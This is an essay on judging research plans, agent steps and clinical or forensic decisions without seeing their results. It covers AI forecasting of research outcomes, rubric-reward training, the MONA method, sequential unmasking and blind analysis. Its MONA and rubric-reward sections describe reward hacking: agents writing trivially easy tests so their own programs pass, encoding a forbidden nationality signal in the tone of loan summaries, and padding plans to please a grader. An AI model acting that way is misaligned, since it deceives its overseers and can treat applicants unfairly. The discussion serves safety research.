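When a plan hasn't been carried out yet, there is no result to redact before an AI judge scores it. AI models can forecast some experimental results well, and models trained on past results can predict which of two research ideas will work better about three times in four. But a plan that is likely to succeed isn't always a good plan, and there is much less evidence that AI judges can recognise good plans.

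### Which idea will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to predict which of two competing research ideas would work better, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. They took the pairs from conference papers and described the ideas without their results. The correct answer was the idea that had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the main model's training cutoff.

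GPT-4.1 picked the winner 51.9 percent of the time, even when it could search older papers. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues call the untrained models no better than random guessing, which slightly understates their performance. They asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and marked the model wrong if it changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25 percent of the time.

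They also compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from language-processing research. A majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be between about 50 and 78 percent.

Papers usually report that their new method beat the old ones, so a model could do well just by choosing the newer idea. The trained system doesn't seem to have done this, because it was about as accurate when the older idea had won. On a harder test, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs of ideas based on unpublished projects, but guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 8 percent of the time.

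Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public rankings of AI methods. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without that training. A version that also explained its choices scored 71.35 percent. The training and test pairs cover the same years, so the models may have read about some of the results, but Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to newer papers from other fields and to Wen and colleagues' pairs.

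### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The unpublished projects came from an experiment that tested whether early opinions of an idea change once people see its results. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it.

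Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas from 1 to 10. A second group, drawn from a similar population, then scored the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were:

| | Novelty | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

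The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas at first, but later lost that lead. The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Both groups were small, so the data can't rule out a moderate positive correlation, and disagreement among reviewers would lower the measured correlation.

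The later scores aren't a perfect standard either. The AI ideas lost about a point for novelty and the human ideas lost almost nothing, even though an experiment can't change how novel an idea is and the researchers had altered only the details of the experiments. A full paper may have made similar earlier work easier to notice. But the reviewers may also have marked disappointing ideas down for novelty, which would be outcome bias.

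The judges in this experiment were people, but any judge of an untested idea would face similar difficulties. Some problems were visible in advance. One AI plan relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and others left out obvious comparisons or would have been expensive to run. A careful AI judge with a search engine might catch these. Judging whether a method will work is harder, and one early reviewer admitted that it was "pretty hard to predict".

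### Forecasting experiments on people

AI models have done better at forecasting the results of social science experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the simulated answers between versions. The forecasts were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual effects.

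A high correlation means that the model largely predicted which effects would be bigger, but its estimates of their size could still be wrong. GPT-4 systematically overestimated them. Its correlations were lower for 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

Further training can also improve a model's predictions of how people respond in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual answers from past experiments. Its predictions for studies left out of that training were 26 percent closer to the real distribution of answers than the original model's.

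The most recent test is closest to what a referee does at Stage 1. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers that came out after its training cutoff. Its forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily, allow a comparison with simpler methods:

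| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was therefore 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies, which nobody could forecast.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time did so 75 to 83 percent of the time. Predictions with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors.

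To guard against leakage, Vivalt gave the models no internet access and required them to report any results they remembered. They reported remembering none from the papers in the analysis, but recognised some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded because the findings were public. Vivalt also removed the papers that the models forecast best, in case they had seen those results, and the models still did better than the simple averages.

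But these studies had detailed plans and results that closely matched those plans, and such studies may be the easiest to forecast. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), earlier research on economic field experiments found blind spots on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity.

### Is prediction the right test?

A company choosing between two ways to test its chatbot needs a judge that can predict which will work better. But a journal shouldn't reject a study of whether naps improve memory just because a judge correctly predicts that they won't.

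A judge that favours predictable success could do harm. Vivalt asks what we gain from research whose results a model can already forecast, and suggests that researchers focus on questions where forecasts are uncertain. If a model justifiably gives a result a 95 percent probability, the experiment will probably teach us little.

The probability of success also doesn't measure how much success would be worth. Suppose one idea has an 80 percent chance of cutting a program's running costs by 2 percent, and another has a 10 percent chance of cutting them by half. The first is far more likely to work, but its expected savings are 1.6 percent, compared with 5 percent for the second.

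A fairer test would have the judge of a study plan predict things that a good plan should make more likely. For the nap study, these might include whether the memory test passes its outcome-neutral checks, whether enough volunteers finish, and whether another laboratory gets the same answer. The judge could predict all of these without favouring either result.

### Reviewing study plans and checking papers against them

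AI reviewers may be better suited to Stage 1 than to ordinary peer review. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviews did. Neglecting novelty matters less at PCI Registered Reports, which tells referees to ignore it. But a Stage 1 reviewer also has to notice problems specific to a study, such as the unsuitable film in the nap study, and a general preference for sound methods wouldn't be enough to find them.

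One way to test AI reviewers would be to give them first drafts of plans and count how many of the human referees' objections they also raise. The reviews would have to be published after the model's training cutoff.

Checking a finished paper against its plan looks more mechanical. An AI system could list the planned sample size, exclusions and analyses, then look for each in the paper. In the nap study, the plan said to keep the volunteers who never fell asleep, so the system should detect it if the psychologists had left them out.

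To score the forecasts, Vivalt had to do something similar. AI models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 5,307 could be paired with a reported result. Converting the results to a common scale and removing those that weren't treatment effects left 3,068. About half of these then failed a check on whether the paper had answered the same question.

The questions covered many subgroups and time periods, and some plans were vague about details, so the mismatches don't mean the economists abandoned half of their plans. An automatic check of this kind would produce many false alarms if it treated every mismatch as a broken promise. An editor would still have to decide which mismatches mattered.

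### Training a model to write better plans

Once an AI judge can score plans, developers can use its scores to train another model to write plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, without anyone carrying out the plans.

For each published paper, an AI model wrote a research goal and a rubric listing ten things that a good plan for reaching that goal should include. The model in training, Qwen3 30B, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model then graded the plan using the rubric. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan was too long.

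The rubric let the copy grade plans it couldn't have written. But the rubrics came from finished studies, so they may reflect some hindsight. An item might seem essential only because it was part of a successful study, when a different plan might have worked just as well.

Machine-learning experts compared the trained and original models' plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and rated it 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the original model's plan. They expected it to lead to better results 73 percent of the time, but judged it more feasible only 36 percent of the time and clearer to carry out only 44 percent of the time.

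The model also began to exploit its grader. The frozen copy's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rated the plans as improving. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

A stronger judge can reveal this problem, but it may have its own weaknesses. A panel of three leading models agreed only modestly with the experts about which plans were better (kappa 0.30). The experts' opinions are also uncertain evidence, because early scores predicted little in Si and colleagues' experiment. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so we don't know whether the training led to better research.

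### Rewarding a step for how useful it looks

Goel and colleagues left results out because collecting them would have been slow and expensive. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving out some results can be safer even when they are available. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's choice at each step to increase the total reward from that step onwards:

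*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

The first step therefore gets credit for everything it leads to, including a trick that pays off much later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the first step on only two things:

*r*₁ + *a*₁

Here *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *a*₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can predict any distance ahead, but its estimate must not depend on what the step actually leads to. The second step gets its own reward and approval, and neither affects training on the first step.

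In one experiment, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. For example, the program might have to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The agent writes ten tests, and an AI judge scores whether each is valid and correct, but not whether they cover a good range of triangles. This score serves as the overseer's approval. The agent then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes.

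The agent can cheat by testing only triangles with three equal sides. All ten tests are correct, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass them. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so if an honest program would pass seven of ten varied tests, the rewards are roughly:

| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
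| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training compares the totals, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step by comparing only the first row, which gives the agent no incentive to write easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents ten times with each method, using the same rewards. The ordinary agents earned more reward, but their programs did worse on a set of good tests that weren't used in training. These tests had the same role as the hidden check in the software-testing experiment.

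### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, but this is no loss when the ordinary agent earns the extra reward by cheating. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loans from its own summaries. The applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, expressing more doubts about English applicants than about Welsh ones with the same finances. The MONA agent did about as well as it could without knowing nationality, so it gave up as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy that it could have gained only by using the forbidden information.

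An agent trained with MONA performs worse when a good strategy looks bad to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still catch by monitoring.

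MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. The agent could write a program that hard-codes the expected answer to each test, or describe a poor step in a way that flatters the overseer.

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the agent make the loan decision, then used the copy's success as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

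Even an overseer that never sees a result can cause this problem if it predicts the result too well. Farquhar and colleagues imagine people betting on how much reward a loan summary will earn. Some bettors might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward, which would teach the agent to keep cheating. So developers should test an overseer's forecasts against what they really want, such as a fair decision, rather than against the reward.

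MONA depends on the quality of the overseer in other ways too. One of Farquhar and colleagues' simplest tests is a game about pushing boxes into a hole, which used exact approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces this with approval from trained models and reports a trade-off between safety and capability.

### Good plans or plans that look good?

Supporters of judging plans in advance point out that results can be slow, noisy or dangerous to wait for. A medical researcher can't let a half-trained model try bad treatment plans on patients to see which fail. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent may learn to manipulate the results.

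Critics reply that a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. Goel and colleagues' results with a weaker grader show that this can happen, and Si and colleagues' experiment shows that even experts can be impressed by ideas that later disappoint. Farquhar and colleagues describe an opposing proposal by Liang and others, which is to show overseers a simulation of the results of an AI system's advice before they rate it. That should lower the ratings of flattering but useless advice, but it also gives the system an incentive to manipulate the simulated results.

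The two sides disagree partly about how closely a judge's scores track the quality of plans, and whether they still do after a model has trained on those scores. Researchers could measure both. An AI judge would first score a large set of plans, then other people would carry out the plans and measure the results without knowing the scores. They would have to include plans with low scores to find out whether the judge had rejected good ones.

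If the true correlation between scores and results were 0.3, an experiment would need about this many plans to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

n = (2.80 / arctanh 0.3)² + 3 ≈ 85

This would take nearly 8,800 hours of work at 103 hours per project, the figure from Si and colleagues' experiment. AI agents might do it more cheaply for research that needs only a computer.

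Half of the plans (about 85) should come from a model before it has trained on the judge's scores, and the other half from the same model afterwards. If training raises both the scores and the quality of the results, the supporters are right about that judge, but if it raises only the scores, the critics are right.

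## What does hiding the result cost, and when should it be revealed?

Hiding a result can delay research, discourage exploration and make the judge's task harder. The most serious drawback is that some mistakes show up only in the result. Organisers can catch some of these mistakes by revealing the result after the judge has recorded a verdict. Some forensic scientists and physicists work this way, although there is little evidence that it makes their final conclusions more accurate.

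### Delay and lost freedom

Stage 1 review delays the start of a study. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) respond to this and nine other common concerns about the format in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*. They accept that two rounds of review probably take longer than one, but argue that authors save time later because they don't have to submit a finished paper to one journal after another. They write that there are no good data on which route is faster overall, partly because a fair comparison is hard to find.

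Either an ordinary paper or a registered report could spend less total time under review. As a rough calculation, suppose that every journal takes three months to decide on an ordinary paper and accepts one in four. The average paper then goes to four journals and spends 12 months under review. A registered report that needs six months for Stage 1 and two for Stage 2 will finish four months sooner, but a rejection or two at Stage 1 could eliminate that advantage. The psychologists studying naps would also have to wait six months before recruiting anyone, which may be too long for a doctoral student with three years of funding.

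Researchers who use existing data also risk Stage 1 referees finding a fatal flaw when it is too late to collect the data differently.

Registered reports can include exploratory analyses if they are labelled. Syed and Frankenhuis concede that the format may not suit an entirely exploratory study, though they suspect that many researchers who say they are exploring really have hypotheses. But researchers may not use the freedom to explore. At the *Journal of Accounting Research*, authors of registered reports did less work than usual once they had their results.

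Referees can also influence a study before it is run, and may ask the researchers to add a favourite topic or questionnaire. Syed and Frankenhuis reply that authors have always complained about demanding referees, and that in their own experience Stage 1 reviews are more collaborative. They have edited and written registered reports, and a journal invited their article to introduce the format to its readers, so it is partly advocacy. Their best argument may be a comparison with American doctoral degrees, where a committee approves the student's proposal and a student who then does the work competently passes whatever the findings.

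### Harder judgments and extra labour

Referees who tried results-blind review often found it harder. Knowing the result can give a judge a shortcut, but judging without it isn't necessarily worse. The Dutch doctors who read the cases without their endings had less information than their colleagues, but their ratings matched the intended quality of the care more closely.

Hiding the result also takes labour. In the English study of emergency admissions, copying and masking cost £3 a record. Rebuilding a patient's history without the ending, as the French researchers did for each child, must take far longer. Software can cut an AI agent's trajectory at any step, but judging 30 steps separately would cost about $6 at the *K-Bench* price. A hospital or company with a small budget could review only a random sample of its cases this way.

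### Faults that the record doesn't show

Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 cases and 100 of them contain a fault. In 30 of those, the fault left no trace in the record, as when a surgeon nicks a blood vessel without noticing. Even a perfect reviewer who sees only the records can find at most 70 of the faults.

The hospital then reveals the results. Suppose that hidden faults harm half of the patients and sound care harms 5 percent. The 930 cases in which the reviewer found nothing wrong divide like this:

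| | Harmed | Unharmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Sound care | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 870 | 930 |

Learning that a patient was harmed raises the probability of a hidden fault from about 3 percent (30 in 930) to 25 percent (15 in 60). If the hospital reviews those 60 cases again, for example by interviewing the staff, it can expect to find 15 more faults, provided the interviews uncover what the notes left out. That would bring its total from 70 faults to 85, but it would still miss the 15 hidden faults that harmed nobody.

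So the harm justifies investigating the 60 cases but not marking them all down, because 45 of the patients received sound care. The share of investigations that find a fault also depends on how often sound care ends badly. If 20 percent of patients who received sound care were harmed, the hospital would have 195 cases to investigate and would find a fault in one out of 13. If 1 percent were harmed, it would have 24 cases and would find a fault in nearly two thirds of them.

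### Judge first, then look

In staged unblinding, the reviewer first judges the case without the result and records a score, the reasons for it and their confidence in it. The organisers lock that judgment and then reveal the result. The reviewer can now give a second score but has to document and explain each change. The organisers keep both scores.

Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure for comparing evidence from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes an FBI error that shows why they wanted one. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was not his. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene, then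 reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. The examiners who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) sets out a procedure for interpreting DNA evidence, which can be ambiguous when a sample is old or mixes several people's DNA. The analyst first interprets the sample from the scene, estimates how many people contributed to it, and lists which genetic variants would include or exclude a person. If the sample should contain the victim's DNA, the analyst then sees the victim's profile and updates the list. The laboratory next calculates how common matching profiles are in the population, and the analyst sees the suspect's profile only after that. A separate case manager, who knows the background, decides which tests to run.

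The procedure let analysts change their original interpretation freely if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues argued in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) that this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits the changes. A laboratory might cap their number, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It might also ask examiners how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. Examiners could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but would need a blind review by a second examiner to change confident ones.

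In 2021 Dror and Kukucka expanded the method to forensic work that doesn't involve comparing two samples, such as investigating a death. Examiners decide in advance what information to look at and in what order, based on its relevance, objectivity and potential to bias them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, reported that the researchers were looking for laboratories to test how well the worksheet works.

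### Does the order change the conclusion?

When Krane and colleagues published their proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells replied that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, noted that several of the experiments Krane's group cited in their defence had tested students instead of qualified examiners.

Later experiments with practitioners fill part of this gap. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 170 fingerprint examiners each compare 22 pairs of prints. The software showed them only the unknown print until they had marked its minutiae, the points where ridges end or divide. It then showed them the known print and recorded what they changed. Examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90 percent of the comparisons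 that ended in a correct identification, but in 28 percent of those that ended in a correct exclusion.

Many of the changes were probably improvements. Even when examiners reached no conclusion, they added or deleted minutiae in 56 percent of comparisons when the prints came from the same finger and in 23 percent when they didn't. Seeing the matching print seems to have drawn their attention to details that were really there. A panel of examiners who reviewed a small sample of the changes found most reasonable, but a few participants had marked features that nobody could have detected without seeing the known print.

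The experiment's one false identification involved the most extreme changes. The examiner marked 17 minutiae on the unknown print, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 after seeing the known print. None of the ten other examiners who received the same pair called it a match. A locked first analysis makes a reversal like this easy to spot, but one error isn't enough to tell how reliably such a reversal signals a mistake. Because all the examiners worked in the same order, the experiment also can't show whether locking the first analysis prevented any mistakes.

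Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, did vary the order. They recruited 252 people through a professional organisation for medical examiners and showed them autopsy photographs of four people who had each died of a single gunshot wound. Participants also received background information, such as witness accounts, that pointed to suicide in one version and homicide in the other. They gave a verdict after each kind of information and couldn't change the first.

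When the background came second, 45 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 16 percent when the photographs came second. These were the final verdicts of suicide and homicide across the four cases:

| Background pointed to | Background came | Suicide | Homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Before the photographs | 59 | 20 |
| Suicide | After the photographs | 94 | 5 |
| Homicide | Before the photographs | 4 | 82 |
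| Homicide | After the photographs | 6 | 99 |

Showing participants the photographs first did not weaken the background's influence on their final verdicts. When the background pointed to suicide, its influence seems to have been stronger if it came last. Many participants gave other verdicts or none, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Participants also weren't necessarily wrong to follow the background, since a photograph of a wound often can't show who fired the gun. But if staging doesn't protect the final verdict, organisers who keep only that verdict lose most of the benefit, because the locked verdict is their only record of what participants concluded from the photographs alone.

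If irrelevant information leads forensic examiners to accept weaker matches, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. This finding comes from a statistical model based on the accuracy of real fingerprint examiners, which Thompson used in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* to test the argument that background information makes examiners more accurate. Juries can also double count background information. If a suspect's confession sways the fingerprint examiner, a jury that hears about both the confession and the match will treat them as independent evidence.

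### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists sometimes hide results from themselves to break a habit described in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*. An experimenter whose answer disagrees with the accepted theory looks for mistakes, usually finds one, and keeps fixing mistakes until the answer agrees. The experimenter then stops looking, so any mistakes that push the answer towards the expected value remain.

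In a blind analysis, physicists make all their choices about the data before they see the answer. One method is to have a computer add a secret number to the result and remove it only when the analysis is final. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early blind analysis by Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus, and Dunnington didn't measure that angle accurately until everything else was ready to publish.

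Teams that map the universe's matter do this routinely. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), researchers shifted their main results by random amounts, up to five times the statistical uncertainty, and listed in advance the tests that the analysis had to pass. After it passed, they removed the shifts and changed nothing. For *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023), the team agreed beforehand to publish whatever they found and not to alter the method. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020) allowed further analyses after the reveal but required the researchers to describe them in a separate section.

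Researchers can still catch errors while the result is hidden. In *KiDS+VIKING-450* (2018), the researchers worked with three versions of their data without knowing which was real. All three gave an implausibly low density of matter, which led them to find two mistakes in their analysis. They could notice this because they had hidden only the quantity they most wanted to measure.

Sometimes a problem becomes obvious only after the reveal. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes physicists' unwritten rule to change nothing at that point unless it would look stupid not to. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every signal turns out to have arrived at midnight on the first weekend of the month.

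The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends it for psychology in addition to preregistration. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst works on the disguised version. This partly answers the worry about exploration, because the analyst can adapt to unexpected features of the data without knowing which choices favour the hypothesis.

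The evidence that blind analysis changes conclusions is mostly circumstantial. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested it to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks, and the group never published another result on them. Some measurements made before blinding became common agree with theory more closely than their margins of error should allow. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, is sceptical and argues that scientists introduced blinding because people in experiments can pick up clues from the experimenter. Electrons can't pick up such clues, but the experimenter still has to decide which data to keep. According to *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), comparable sky surveys have made few or no changes after unblinding. This shows that researchers can keep to the procedure, but it doesn't show that they would have reached different answers without it.

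### Staging a case review

A clinic could use two stages to review the trainee who mistook a blood clot for pneumonia. The reviewer first reads the record up to when the patient left, gives the trainee 5 out of 10, and notes "fairly confident; should have considered a clot". The clinic saves this score so that it can't be changed, then gives the reviewer the ambulance record and the hospital scan.

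The reviewer should now change the score only because of something the trainee knew, did or could have found out at the time. Suppose the ambulance crew wrote, "Patient says she told the doctor about her swollen calf." The trainee's notes don't mention the calf, so the trainee may have made a mistake that the reviewer couldn't see from the notes, and the clinic should ask the trainee about it. The size of the clot on the scan is no reason to change the score, since the trainee had no scan.

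The clinic should reveal good results as well as bad ones. If reviewers take a second look only when a patient has come to harm, they will find hidden faults only in those cases, and the doctors whose patients were unlucky will seem more careless than other doctors. The clinic should base the trainee's appraisal on the blind score, corrected only for new facts that it has confirmed. It can use everything it has learned to decide how to prevent missed clots in future.

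### What a gap between the two scores can mean

Suppose reviewers' scores fall by an average of one point when they learn that a patient was harmed. Outcome bias could explain the drop, but the result may also have exposed hidden faults, or some reviewers may have read the file more carefully the second time. Their written reasons help to separate these explanations. If a reviewer cites the swollen calf, the clinic can check it, but a reviewer could write "the trainee should have been more careful" just from knowing the result.

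The invented hospital gives a rough limit on how many verdicts reviewers can correctly change to "faulty" after learning that a patient was harmed. Among harmed patients whose records looked sound, only a quarter had received faulty care. If reviewers fault the care in half of those cases, at least half of their new verdicts must be wrong.

A small gap doesn't prove that reviewers are unbiased. They may stick to a score they no longer believe in order to seem consistent, or they may have guessed the result before giving their first score.

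These explanations are easier to test with an AI judge, because it can score the same trajectory in several separate sessions. In one session, it scores the work blind, then scores it again after learning that the task failed. In a control session, it scores the work blind, then rescores it with no new information. The control is needed because language models may change an answer just because someone asks them to reconsider, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic test. If the average score falls from 3.6 to 2.9 after the reveal, but only to 3.5 in the control, then about 0.6 points of the fall come from learning the result.

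In a third session, the judge sees the result from the beginning. If its score there is much lower than 2.9, the judge in the staged session was probably holding on to its earlier score.

To find out whether the 0.6 points are bias, the organisers can ask the judge which step it now rates as wrong, then have a fresh judge rate that step without seeing the result. If the fresh judge also finds a mistake, seeing the failure probably helped the first judge find a real one. If it doesn't, outcome bias is more likely. The organisers could also tell the judge that a successful task had failed, and check whether it then marks a step as wrong.

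### When to hide, stage or reveal

Organisers should hide the result throughout when the record is nearly complete, luck strongly affects the result, and the score will be used to reward or punish someone. This applies to a journal deciding whether to publish a sound study. It also applies to a company that uses complete logs to compare AI agents' decisions, provided the judge has the task's rules and source material.

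Staging is better when the record may leave out faults, sound decisions rarely end badly, and somebody has the time and authority to investigate. Routine surgery often meets these conditions. If the hospital can't interview anyone or examine the patient again, revealing the result gives reviewers a reason for suspicion that they can't check.

Open review suits questions about the result itself, such as whether an operation is worth offering or why a program still fails a test. Urgency can also matter more than fairness to the person under review. If three patients collapse after injections from the same batch of a drug, the staff should check the batch at once. Reviewers who haven't heard about the collapses can rate the doctors' decisions later.
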